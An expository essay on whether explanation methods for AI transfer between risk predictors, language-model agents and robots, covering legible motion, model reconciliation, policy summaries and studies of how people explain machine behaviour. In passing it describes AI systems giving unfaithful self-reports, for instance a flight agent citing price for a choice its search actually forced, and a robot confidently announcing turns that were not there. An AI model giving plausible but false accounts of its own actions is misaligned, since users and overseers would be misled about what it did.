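# Whether explanation methods built for one kind of AI system work for others

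## What it means for an explanation method to transfer

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field that tries to give people usable accounts of why an AI system behaved as it did. An explanation method is a procedure for producing and presenting such an account. It might draw a bar chart of the factors behind a credit score, have a robot speak a sentence, or summarise the steps a piece of software took. Researchers built most of these methods for a particular kind of system, and the kinds differ a lot. Transfer means using a method on a different kind of system from the one it was built for. The term also covers carrying over a way of presenting or testing explanations, or what a user has learned from them. Whether what was transferred still works is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because "works" covers several things that can fail independently.

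### Three systems and what people ask about them

Three invented cases show how much the systems differ. In the first, a hospital robot carrying medicine from the pharmacy to a ward leaves its usual corridor and takes a longer route, and a nurse waiting for the delivery wants to know why. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) describes a line of research that treats explanation as repairing a mismatch between what the user expected and what the robot did. The route-planning software often can't provide this explanation by itself. *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a path planner returns a path or a failure message and gives no reason why another route would not work. People nearby may be able to fix the problem, but only if they learn what the obstacle is and what change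 would clear it. A message that a linen cart is blocking the corridor and that the robot cannot push it would therefore help the nurse much more than a bare report of an obstruction.

Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, divide such questions more finely. In their example, a user asks a robot for a cold fizzy drink and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user may ask what it is doing, how it will get a cold drink from the pantry (it will add ice), and why it went there. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they distinguish two meanings of "why". It can mean "how come?", which calls for a cause (somebody drank the cold one this morning), or "what for?", which calls for a purpose (the robot is saving the cold one for the user's outing later).

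Explaining a program that scores disease risk involves a narrower question. Given a patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history, the program might estimate an 18 percent chance of heart disease within ten years. The doctor wants to know which of those entries raised the estimate, and perhaps what would lower it. Sakai and Nagai observe that users don't ask what a system like this is doing because they already share its task, whereas people do not share a robot's body, background knowledge or context.

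The last case is software that rebooks flights. After an airline cancels a traveller's flight, the traveller asks the software for a replacement that lands before noon. The software searches, reads the fare rules, cancels the old booking and buys a flight that lands at four in the afternoon. The traveller wants to know where the software went wrong. It may have misread the request, searched the wrong date, or lost the noon limit between steps.

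The risk program is a static predictor, meaning that people judge it on one output for one input. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) write such a system as y = f(x) in *From Features to Actions*. For the risk program, x is the patient's record and y is the score. A static predictor can work in any way internally, so a neural network that loops through many steps is still one if people judge only its final answer.

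The rebooking software is a language-model agent, meaning a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools (a flight search, a payment form) and reading the results. It has no single output to explain. It has a trajectory, which Chaduvula and colleagues write as

τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)

where s_t is the agent's internal state at step t, a_t is the action it takes and o_t is what it observes in return. Success and failure belong to the whole sequence. Every step of the rebooking may look sensible taken singly.

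The delivery robot is an embodied agent, a system with a physical or simulated body that acts in an environment. It would be a social robot if its makers had built it to interact with people rather than only to deliver medicine. It also has a trajectory, made up of positions, motor commands and laser readings, which makes it more like the flight agent than the risk program. Unlike both, it moves through a corridor where people can watch it.

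### Four things that can move

When someone proposes to take an explanation method from one of these systems to another, at least four different things might make the trip:

- the procedure that produces the content, such as an algorithm that works out which inputs mattered;
- the form and channel, such as a sentence, a chart or a glance, on a screen or over a loudspeaker;
- the test of success, meaning whatever an evaluator measures to decide whether the explanation was any good;
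- the user's own understanding, which goes wherever the user goes.

Attribution, a common way to explain a risk score, gives each input a score for its influence on the output. An engineer can run the same algorithm on the flight agent, at the step where it picked a flight, and get scores for words such as "cheapest" and "noon". The procedure has transferred, but the traveller still does not know at which step the noon limit was lost. Chaduvula and colleagues argue that step-by-step attributions can be informative for agents, but only alongside the set of actions the agent could have taken, the state that shaped its choice, and a way to combine the local explanations into an account of the whole run. With so much added, it is debatable whether this is still the same method.

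An explanation's form and channel can transfer even when the procedure that produces it cannot. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a case in which a robot patrols a rehabilitation unit and alerts the nursing staff to hazards such as a patient on the floor. The alerts arrive on the staff's phones, with an optional interface for explanations. The flight agent could use the same kind of screen and even the same kind of sentence, "I did A because of B". But while the delivery robot's designers can fill in B from the planner's map of the corridor, the flight agent's B may be just more text from the language model, which may or may not match what drove the choice. Channels that depend on a body are harder to transfer. A robot can turn its head towards the linen cart, a social cue that people read as they would read another person's, but the risk program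 has no body and can't give such a cue.

A test can be reused on a new kind of AI system even if the explanation method it was designed for doesn't transfer. *Transferable XAI* (2026) had participants estimate an AI system's output first with the explanation's factors hidden and then with them shown. An evaluator could run a similar exercise with the traveller, or ask the nurse to predict which corridor the robot will take this evening. Tests of an explanation's accuracy are harder to transfer. For a static predictor, Chaduvula and colleagues change the input slightly and check that the most influential features keep their ranking, which a computer can repeat thousands of times. For agents, they propose, among other checks, replaying the run with the same tools and random seeds. An evaluator can't exactly reproduce how visitors move through a hospital corridor, so they have to rely on a simulator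 or logs.

Users can unintentionally apply what they learned about one system's explanations to another's. Suppose the nurse has learned that the robot's stated reason always names a real obstacle. That evening, the nurse asks a flight agent why it chose the afternoon flight and trusts the answer in the same way. That trust was justified for the robot but may well be misplaced for the flight agent.

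### Faithful, plausible, understood, trusted

Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what produced the behaviour. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Sakai and Nagai illustrate the difference with a system that diagnoses influenza. People readily accept joint pain as a ground for the diagnosis, but no rational adult would accept a scraped knee, even if it did weigh heavily in the model's output. In that case, the scraped-knee explanation would be faithful but implausible, and it may be the most useful one available to an engineer looking for a bug.

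The opposite failure is the bigger worry with language models. Chaduvula and colleagues note that the reasoning steps a model writes out are self-reports, which can be both persuasive and misleading. The flight agent may write that it chose the afternoon flight for its price, even though the morning flights never appeared in its search results.

Comprehension and trust differ in a similar way. Comprehension is a user's ability to predict, correct or contest what the system does, as distinct from feeling informed. Trust is a willingness to rely on the system, and it can grow without any increase in comprehension. Sakai and Nagai suggest that a listener who sees the speaker trying to bridge the gap between them may trust the speaker more, even if the gap remains. They base this on accounts of how people explain things to each other and did not test it experimentally. In the corridor, for example,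 the robot might stop, face the nurse, apologise and promise to hurry. The nurse might then trust it more without being any better able to predict which way it will go tomorrow.

### Explaining afterwards, or building a system people can follow

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that accounts for a system's action after it happens. The alternative is to design the system so that people can understand it directly. Linear models and decision trees are the usual examples among static predictors. If the risk program were a simple points table, with two points for smoking and three for high blood pressure, the doctor could add up the score by hand and would need no separate method. It would also have no explanation procedure to transfer to another system, such as a robot, because the readability is a property of the table itself.

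Robots have their own version of understandability by design. Sakai and Nagai trace research on explainable planning back to human-aware planning, in which the robot picks a plan that a person would expect, so that nobody needs to ask for an explanation. This has limits because robots' bodies and abilities differ from people's. A robot will sometimes have good reason to follow a plan that no person would have thought of, and then it has to explain. The right balance between choosing expected plans and explaining unexpected ones depends on the job. A team of people and robots at a disaster site may have no time for explanations, while a household robot generally does.

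Developers can make a language-model agent's actions readable by design if they have it log every tool call. The log does not by itself explain why the agent took those actions, and Chaduvula and colleagues class the explanations they derive from such logs as post-hoc.

### From expert systems to two fields of research

Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, date the beginnings of explanation research to the late 1970s, when researchers started to study how expert systems could present their explanations in readable form. An expert system applies rules that engineers have written down from specialists' knowledge. Users of MYCIN, a prominent consultation program for diagnosing infectious diseases, could ask specific questions about a decision and see the rules behind it. Since those rules were the program's reasoning, a report of them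 was almost automatically faithful. It was also fairly easy to make the explanations plausible, because the rules had come from doctors.

Later systems lost that convenience, and research went in two directions. Models that learn from data contain no hand-written rules, so machine-learning researchers developed post-hoc tools such as LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods. Robotics researchers were more concerned with whether the people around a robot could tell what it was doing and what it would do next, which they described in terms of transparency, legibility, expressivity and predictability. Researchers have not agreed on how the two fields are related. Wallkötter and colleagues define the explainability of embodied social agents as the ability to give information about their inner workings through social cues, so that an observer can infer how or why they behave as they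 do, and they treat the whole area as a subcategory of explainable AI. Sakai and Nagai deliberately leave explainable AI out of their survey because they see it as serving experts who are debugging a model, whereas a robot has to communicate its goals to the people it works among. One would expect a fair amount of transfer on the subcategory view, while on Sakai and Nagai's view a method from the risk program would first have to be shown to be useful on the delivery robot.

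### When a general-purpose model drives the robot

By late 2026, it is no longer safe to assume that a language model and a robot are different things, as it was when both surveys were written. In September, an OpenAI employee gave a cheap robot arm and a set of brushes to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, called the results after five iterations astonishingly good.

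In November, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reported a larger test, in which leading language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes and had a perfect record on the toy piano, abacus and conveyor tasks. Every model did badly at household chores. Across 90 episodes, five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The notes and code are of some interest for explanation because they give a method something readable to work from. Code that the robot ran is decent evidence of what it did, while the notes are a self-report like any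 other.

Other robots divide the work between models. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a vision-language-action model from Google DeepMind, which turns images and instructions into movements. According to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026), humanoid robots on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany used it in a proof of concept to sort metal brackets into containers and succeeded 96 percent of the time. Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands, while a separate reasoning model handled the workflow. An engineer would probably start with the reasoning model to find out why a robot moved on to the next container, and with Gemini Robotics 2.5 to find out why it dropped a bracket.

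*Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on the MIT website, suggests that AI agents may soon be able to use any physical robot as a tool, although slow responses and doubts about reliability still stand in the way. The delivery robot would then be one more tool alongside the flight search, and the system in charge of it would be both an embodied agent and a language-model agent. Anthropic found in its own tests that models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or used simple orientation tools. How a language model controls the robot also affects what it can explain. If it only tells the controller to go to the ward, and the controller steers around the linen cart, the nurse who asks about the detour will get a fluent answer from the language model, even though the controller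 chose the route.

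## How robots explain themselves

Roboticists were working on questions like the nurse's well before language models could write the answers. Several of their methods produce no sentences, or generate the wording only as the last step. They start from something the robot already has, such as its path, its plan or a log of past actions, and determine what an observer would need to understand it.

### Motion that shows a goal

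Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare legible motion to the careful handwriting people use when writing for others, which nobody expects to find in a diary. Their running example is an arm reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. A straight reach is predictable, but for much of the way it could be aimed at either object. If the arm swings out to the side, away from the wrong object, an observer can tell earlier which one it is reaching for.

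To plan such a movement, the robot needs a model of how the observer reasons. Dragan and Srinivasa assume, following research in psychology, that people expect others to act efficiently. A cost function defines "efficient", for instance as a short path. The observer treats costlier paths as exponentially less likely, though never impossible. Bayes' rule, with an approximation that counts only the cheapest way of finishing each path, then turns a partial path into a probability for each goal:

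P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) · exp( V_G(S) − C(S→Q) − V_G(Q) )

Here S is the start, Q is where the robot is now, and P(G) is the prior, or how likely goal G seemed before the robot moved. V_G(S) is the lowest possible cost of getting from the start to G, C(S→Q) is the cost so far, and V_G(Q) is the lowest possible remaining cost. The sign ∝ means that the results still need to be scaled to add up to one. The exponent is zero if the robot has incurred no extra cost on the way to G, and it falls as the path looks more like a detour.

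Suppose the delivery robot could be heading for the ward or the laundry, and the two seem equally likely at first. Each is 10 units from the start. The robot has travelled 6 units and would need another 5 to reach the ward or another 8 to reach the laundry. The ward's score is exp(10 − 6 − 5) = exp(−1), about 0.368, and the laundry's is exp(10 − 6 − 8) = exp(−4), about 0.018. Dividing 0.368 by the sum of the scores gives the ward a probability of about 0.95, so the observer should be fairly sure the robot is heading there, even though it has not taken the shortest route.

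The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part. If that probability is 0.5, 0.6 and 0.95 at three successive moments, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 0.61. A path that raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 scores 0.86. The robot starts from the most efficient path and changes it in small steps that raise the score. This calculation produces exaggeration, a standard principle of animation, although nobody programmed it in.

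Without a limit, the exaggeration can continue indefinitely. Observers eventually think that the robot has broken down or is pursuing a different goal, which the formula doesn't account for. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient a legible path can be. In their user study, people became more likely to suspect some other goal as the path became less efficient.

They also tested the distinction between legible and predictable movements on 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person. Some viewers had to stop the video as soon as they knew the target. On a score that rewarded early correct guesses, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have scored 2.5. The effect was small, but it did not differ significantly between the dot, the robot and the person.

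The results on predictability were less clear. Other viewers drew the path they expected and then rated how well the video matched it. They expected the dot and the person to move in a straight line, as the cost function implied, but many did not expect this of HERB. When the researchers asked five more people what HERB would do, they got five different answers. One person thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object as a prop.

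The formula needs only a partial path, a list of possible goals, and a cost function that matches what the observer expects, so it can apply to a system without a body. A body still matters for the cost function, because people's expectations depend on what they think the machine can do. A risk program has no path. The flight agent's tool calls form a kind of path, but the traveller would have to watch them as they happened and know what an efficient search looks like.

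Researchers still use the 2013 idea and have broadened it considerably. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested legible motion in a physical task that people and a robot shared, and extended the mathematics to gestures and deception. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) scores robot movements with nearly the same formula, using path length as the cost. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the robot is helping a user and has no goal of its own, so its movements have to show its estimate of the user's goal and how certain that estimate is. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) deals with several observers at once, and with motion that hides a goal as well as motion that reveals one.

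Some of this work no longer involves physical movement. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) traces the research from robot arms to sequences of actions, including versions of the Markov decision process (a standard mathematical model of choice under uncertainty) in which the agent takes the observer's beliefs into account. These versions require only an observer and a choice of actions.

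### Correcting the observer's picture of the world

Sometimes a person can see where a robot is going and still not understand why it acts as it does. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, give the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it drives anywhere. To someone who doesn't know this, both actions look pointless. If the robot justifies its plan using only its own knowledge, the person may still not understand it. Chakraborti and colleagues call that kind of explanation a soliloquy.

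Their alternative, model reconciliation, starts with two written models: the robot's own and its estimate of the human's. Each lists the initial facts, the goal, and the possible actions with their costs, effects and preconditions (what must be true before the robot can act). The robot's plan has the lowest total cost in its own model, but may not in the human's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the human's model, all true in the robot's, that brings the plan closer to having the lowest cost there too. The explanation is complete if the corrections make the plan the lowest-cost one in the human's model.

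Suppose the delivery robot's trip to the ward would take two minutes through a fire door, three by lift, or five along the outer corridor, and the robot takes the outer corridor. The nurse's model of the building is wrong in three ways. The nurse thinks the fire door is unlocked, but it is locked. The nurse also thinks the lift is out of order, but it is working again, and doesn't know that it now requires a staff badge, which the robot does not carry. The method starts from the nurse's model and tries sets of corrections to it, smallest first.

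| What the robot tells the nurse | Fastest route as the nurse then sees it | Is the outer corridor the best choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fire door, 2 minutes | No |
| The lift is working | Fire door, 2 minutes | No |
| The lift requires a badge | Fire door, 2 minutes | No |
| The fire door is locked | Outer corridor, 5 minutes | Yes |
| The fire door is locked and the lift is working | Lift, 3 minutes | No |
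| The fire door is locked and the lift requires a badge | Outer corridor, 5 minutes | Yes |

"The fire door is locked" is therefore the smallest complete explanation. But if a colleague later mentions that the lift is working, the nurse will be puzzled again. Chakraborti and colleagues define a longer explanation that still holds after any further true correction to the listener's beliefs. Here it would include both the locked door and the badge. Neither explanation needs to mention that someone repaired the lift.

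In the experiments, the researchers took three standard planning problems, deleted random parts of the robot's model to create a mistaken "human" one, and had a computer search for explanations. In a problem about a planetary rover, the models differed in ten ways, but the explanation needed only one or two facts. The search slows down quickly as the number of differences grows. On one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. A heuristic and an approximate version of the search helped on at least some of the problems.

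No people took part, so the results cover only the size of explanations and the time needed to compute them, not whether anyone understands them. The method also assumes, generously, that the robot knows what the human believes, in the same format as its own model, and that the human is as good as the robot at finding the best plan. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making*, a 2020 survey, reports that people value some corrections more than others even when the theory treats them as equivalent. A nurse might well prefer a correction about the door to an equally short one about the robot's wheel speeds.

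The requirement that every correction be true in the robot's model is deliberate. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without it, the same search could produce false explanations that make the plan look sensible, including white lies. Even with it, a correction can be wrong about the building if the map is out of date.

This kind of explanation requires a plan, a measure of which plan is best, and two models that a program can compare, but it doesn't require a body. According to the 2020 survey, the idea doesn't depend on how the models are written down. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on the subject, adds that developers could also use a more realistic measure of how far a plan departs from people's expectations and keep much the same algorithms. For example, rebooking software that planned from a written table of fares and seats could explain its choice by correcting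 the traveller's belief that a morning seat was still free. A language model that picks its next tool call by generating text usually has no such table, so somebody would have to build one and show that it matches what the agent does.

### Summaries of what a robot does, and when

Both methods so far deal with a single movement or plan, but a co-worker may be more interested in the robot's habits. In *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, Hayes and Shah (2017) built a system that describes a robot's policy, meaning its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Reading the control code is often little help in understanding the policy, particularly if the robot learned it from data. Their system answers general and targeted questions, and they showed it working with hand-written rules and with two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a program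 learns by trial and error from rewards.

The explanations are built from execution traces, which record the situations a robot met and what it did in them. For the delivery robot, an engineer might collect a few hundred runs and ask when it takes the outer corridor. A program would separate the moments when the robot turned that way from those when it didn't, then look for a short description, in terms the staff know, that fits the first group but not the second. The answer might be "when the fire door is locked or a bed is blocking the main corridor". The program could also use these records to answer "what do you do when a bed is in the way?" by searching from situation to action.

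A summary like this can only be as good as the records. If the fire door has been locked every evening and open during the day, the records fit "in the evening" just as well as "when the door is locked", but the two explanations lead to different predictions for the first evening when someone leaves the door open. The summary is also limited by the choice of vocabulary. A program with no term for "visitors nearby" can't mention them, even if the robot was avoiding them.

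Policy summaries need traces and a vocabulary, but not a body, a planner or a written model of the world. Hayes and Shah could summarise quite different controllers because their analysis works mostly on behaviour. The method would also suit the flight agent's logs, although a program can detect a locked door more reliably than a traveller's request for a cheap flight.

### Three levels of transparency

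Another approach specifies what a robot should tell people and leaves open how to obtain it. The situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Wallkötter and colleagues describe in their review, has three levels:

- the agent's current status and plan;
- the reasoning behind the plan;
- the outcome that the agent projects.

The model's three levels are based on an account of how human operators stay aware of a changing situation by perceiving it, comprehending it and projecting what will happen next. At the first level, the delivery robot might show that it is taking the outer corridor. At the second, it might show that the fire door is locked. At the third, it might show an expected arrival time of 6.40 and a warning that it could be late if the corridor is busy.

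A designer can fill in these levels for almost any agent that has a plan. According to Wallkötter and colleagues, studies that use the model mostly concern decision support, where a person decides whether to accept an agent's suggestion. The studies generally test a virtual agent shaped like a robot, so Wallkötter and colleagues think the findings carry over easily to expert systems and other AI. This seems plausible for the layout of the information. But the model includes no procedure for finding the agent's real reasons, and a designer could fill the second level with a policy summary, a planner's output or a language model's guess.

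### Speech, text, movement and images

A robot has to communicate its explanation, whatever the content. Wallkötter and colleagues, who define explainability in terms of social cues, searched the Scopus database for work from 2009 to 2019 to catalogue the cues in use. They found 263 papers. Two of them judged each paper separately and discussed disagreements, which left 32. Many of the excluded papers were on other topics, such as materials or remote control, and some lacked an embodied agent, an autonomous agent or a human.

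Wallkötter and colleagues sorted the cues into speech, text, movement and imagery, with another group for other or unspecified cues. Speech means words spoken aloud, and text means written words, typically on a screen. Movement covers gestures made purely to communicate and ordinary movements that the robot alters to make them clearer. Imagery means drawings or annotated pictures, also usually on a screen. The review lists twelve papers that used text and five that used speech, so a good part of the explaining was done through text, which a risk program could also use, even though the papers were chosen for their embodied agents. Wallkötter and colleagues were surprised to find no work on beeps or tone of voice, and suspect that their search terms may have missed some.

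Pointing and turning the head require a body, but a program on a screen can convey much of the same information by highlighting an object in a camera image. Legible motion is unusual because a single movement both does the task and communicates the goal. With speech or text, the robot acts and communicates separately, so its explanation can differ from what it does.

Designers can ask other people to propose the cues. In work by Baraka and colleagues that the review singles out for praise, a mobile robot used LED lights to show its internal state. The researchers had people online propose the light patterns, then tested the results in a virtual study and a physical one. Lights are physical parts, but the same procedure would work just as well for choosing and testing icons on a phone.

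On balance, the outcomes counted in the review point to benefits for trust and fewer failures, but comparisons between particular cues often found no significant difference. The review did not establish how the choice of cue should depend on the robot's body and surroundings.

### Language models as the writers

A lot of current work uses a language model to word the robot's explanations. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* describes one example, a robot guide dog. A camera and an object detector list nearby obstacles with their distance and position, and a planner supplies the next stretch of the route. Software converts both to text, from which a language model generates a message of at most eight words for a loudspeaker every two or three seconds, such as "Chair on left, moving right".

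Twelve people followed the robot down a hallway. Two were blind or visually impaired, and ten were sighted and wore eye masks. They rated their satisfaction with the explanations at 3.74 out of 5 when the model received information about both obstacles and the route and spoke every three seconds. The rating dropped to 3.26 when the model received more camera frames and spoke every two seconds. Sighted participants found the faster stream excessive, but the two visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded. Both also said the robot's definite tone made them trust it more, but the tone was not a reliable guide to accuracy because the system sometimes announced turns that weren't there.

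In this system, the sensors and planner provide the facts, and the language model only phrases them. Other systems work from records. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) describes one by Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues that keeps a robot's logs in a searchable database. When a user asks a question, the software retrieves the entries that seem relevant and a language model summarises them. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model without such data may make up a plausible answer.

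A stricter approach puts a formal knowledge base between the robot and the language model. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) use an ontology, which defines the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them so that a program can reason about them. In their test, a person and a robot inspect the cases of computer drives together in a laboratory. The system first measures how much human intervention each run needed, how long it took and how many tasks it had.

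It then classifies every value as typical or atypical, using the narrowest range that covers a chosen share of past runs. If ten runs took 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7, 12 and 15 minutes, and the range must cover eight of them, the range is 4 to 7 minutes, so the 12- and 15-minute runs are atypical. A run is typical overall only if all its values are. The system also uses logical rules to compare runs, for instance to conclude that one was more expensive than another. It retrieves these conclusions as a stiff, wordy narrative, which a language model rewrites. Users can ask for a shorter or clearer version.

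The rewritten explanations were shorter than the originals, scored as more readable, and stayed close to them in meaning, which Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues measured with a semantic similarity score. This score is a useful check, but a text that swaps "more expensive" for "less expensive" can still score as very similar to the original, so proper tests of whether generated explanations are true need to go further. The rewriting step doesn't depend on a robot, but the ontology and its rules are specific to the kind of task and must come from someone who knows that task.

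### What people want to ask

Language models make it easy for people to ask a robot anything, but until recently there was little data on what they would ask. Wachowiak and colleagues showed 100 people videos of household robots (35 seconds long on average) and written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. The participants wrote down questions they would want the robot to answer and rated how important each one was. The researchers sorted the resulting 1,893 questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories.

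Questions about the details of how the robot carried out the task were the most common (21.4 percent), followed by questions about what the robot can do (12.6 percent) and how well it did (10.7 percent). People gave the highest importance ratings to questions about how the robot would handle difficult hypothetical situations and how it makes sure that it acts correctly. Why-questions, the focus of much of the research on explanation, had the second-lowest average rating.

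This weakens the case for model reconciliation, which answers the question "why this plan?". Policy summaries and the third transparency level come closer to what people rated highly, but a summary built from traces gives little information about situations the robot has never met, such as a child running in front of it while a pan of hot oil is on the stove. The ratings also come from people imagining a robot in their home, and someone whose robot has just broken a plate might care more about why it did so.

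People new to robots asked relatively more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done or the state of the room, while people with more experience asked more about difficult situations and how the robot makes decisions. Many of these questions would make sense for the flight agent, too, but the dataset covers only household robots, so it can't show whether travellers would rank them the same way. Developers can already use the questions to decide what a robot should record, since a robot that logs only "cleaned the dishes" can't truthfully tell its owner whether it washed the good knives by hand.

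## The case that one method can serve many kinds of system

The robot methods described so far each have their own requirements for transfer to other systems. Two more general arguments hold that a method built for one kind of system should work for many. The first is about the form of an explanation. It holds that people listen to explanations in much the same way whatever machine gives them, so a form that suits the listener will suit any system. The second is about the procedure that produces an explanation's content. It holds that if the procedure uses only a system's inputs and outputs, the system's internal workings can't get in the way.

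### The same listener for every machine

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller complained that AI researchers mostly relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what lay users need.

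The survey's main finding is that explanations are contrastive. People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil. When the nurse asks why the delivery robot took the outer corridor, the foil is probably taking the main corridor, but it could also be waiting in the pharmacy until the way was clear, which would call for a different answer.

Explanations are also selected. An event can have almost endless causes, and people pick out one or two, with predictable biases. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. It may be true that the robot takes the outer corridor on 30 percent of evenings, but telling the nurse so explains little unless something accounts for the 30 percent. Finally, explanations are social, because the explainer fits them to what the listener already seems to believe, as model reconciliation does almost literally.

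Miller's running example is an imaginary program that classifies pictures of arthropods. When a user asks why it labelled a picture as a spider and not a beetle, it replies that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The program only labels pictures, so Miller clearly means the account to cover more than robots and other systems that act.

Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle made a bolder claim in a 2017 paper, *How People Explain Action (and Autonomous Intelligent Systems Should Too)*. As Miller summarises it, people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the same concepts they use for human behaviour. These concepts, which psychologists call folk psychology, include beliefs, desires and intentions. They also separate reasons from mere causes, much like Dennett's two meanings of "why".

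Thellman and de Graaf, in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, set out what this would require of a robot. It has to distinguish its intentional actions from accidents, and give reasons for the actions and causes for the accidents. It should also explain itself in terms of beliefs and desires. Most people don't expect to hear a decision tree, though one might suit an engineer who has to verify the robot. The delivery robot would therefore tell the nurse that it wanted to reach the ward quickly and believed the fire door was locked.

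Datteri (2025) explains in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* that, in Dennett's theory, a person can ascribe beliefs and desires to a robot without believing that they really exist. One of Dennett's own examples was a chess computer. Even its designers can't predict its moves by working through the program, so an opponent does best to assume that it wants to win and will pick a good move. This approach doesn't depend on the computer having a body. If people ascribe beliefs and desires whenever a system is too complicated to predict otherwise, we should expect them to do so with rebooking software too.

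The argument for transfer is that people use the same habits to understand machines as they use to understand other behaviour, so an explanation that fits those habits should make sense whichever machine gives it. Experiments can test whether people do apply the same habits to machines.

### Explaining the same behaviour in a person and a robot

Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, compared how people interpret the same behaviour in a human and in a robot. They gave 90 university students captioned pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen. Ellis was a person for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. The pictures showed eight behaviours, half of them desirable, such as mopping the floor, and half undesirable, such as burning a cake or lying about having cooked the dinner. The students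 used seven-point scales to rate how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was. They also rated the plausibility of seven kinds of cause, including a conscious goal, an uncontrollable event and a disposition.

The average ratings for intentionality were almost identical, at 4.14 for the person and 4.16 for the robot. Seven kinds of cause and eight behaviours make 56 comparisons (the paper's text gives 58), and only twelve showed a significant difference, nine of them in goals or dispositions. The students thought the person had somewhat more control, with an average of 4.61 against 4.08 for the robot, and the gap was especially large for the lie about dinner.

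The paper's results section says the students saw three of the four undesirable behaviours as less intentional when the robot did them, but its discussion says they saw them as more intentional. The ratings for goals fit the discussion better. For the burnt cake, a conscious goal scored 2.3 as a cause when Ellis was a robot and 1.4 when Ellis was a person.

This is decent evidence that people judge the two similarly, but with fewer than 50 people in each group, the study would probably have missed small differences. The questionnaire also supplied the kinds of cause, so the students had to consider a robot's goals even if they wouldn't have thought of them unprompted.

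In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, Kopecka and Such (2025) showed each of 180 participants in the UK a picture of one of three household robots. On a published human-likeness scale from 0 to 100, Toyota's Human Support Robot scores about 10, the small humanoid Nao 46 and the very lifelike Nadine 97. Participants each read about ten household actions and wrote, in their own words, the explanation they would expect from the robot. Explanations that implied some mental capacity made up 64 percent of the total for the Toyota robot, 72 percent for Nao and 74 percent for Nadine. A human-like appearance thus had a modest effect, and most explanations were of this type even for the least human-like robot.

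Those percentages depend on sorting the answers generously. The study counted "The fridge was empty" as a reference to perception and "To keep the plant healthy" as a reference to desire, although neither mentions a mind. It also had no human condition for comparison. Kopecka and Such caution that the explanations people expect may not be the ones they would prefer or find most useful.

Only two of the 1,800 answers explicitly mentioned an alternative action. This is consistent with Miller's account, in which the alternative, or foil, can remain unspoken. But a robot trained to imitate such answers would rarely state the contrast.

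The evidence also covers machines that look nothing like people. *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025) reports a study of 14 driving scenarios and more than 1,300 explanations people wrote for them. Participants rated explanations that gave a purpose (for example, the car changed lanes to reach its exit) as significantly better than counterfactual ones, which describe what would have happened under other conditions. These ratings did not depend on whether the car drove itself or had a human driver.

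This is probably the best support here for de Graaf and Malle, but it concerns a car, which acts and has a destination. A heart-disease score has no goal, and a doctor who heard that the program "wanted" to warn the patient would learn nothing about the score. The claim about beliefs and desires therefore applies most naturally to systems that act, such as the flight agent. Miller's point about foils also applies to the score, because the doctor may well ask why it is 18 percent and not 10.

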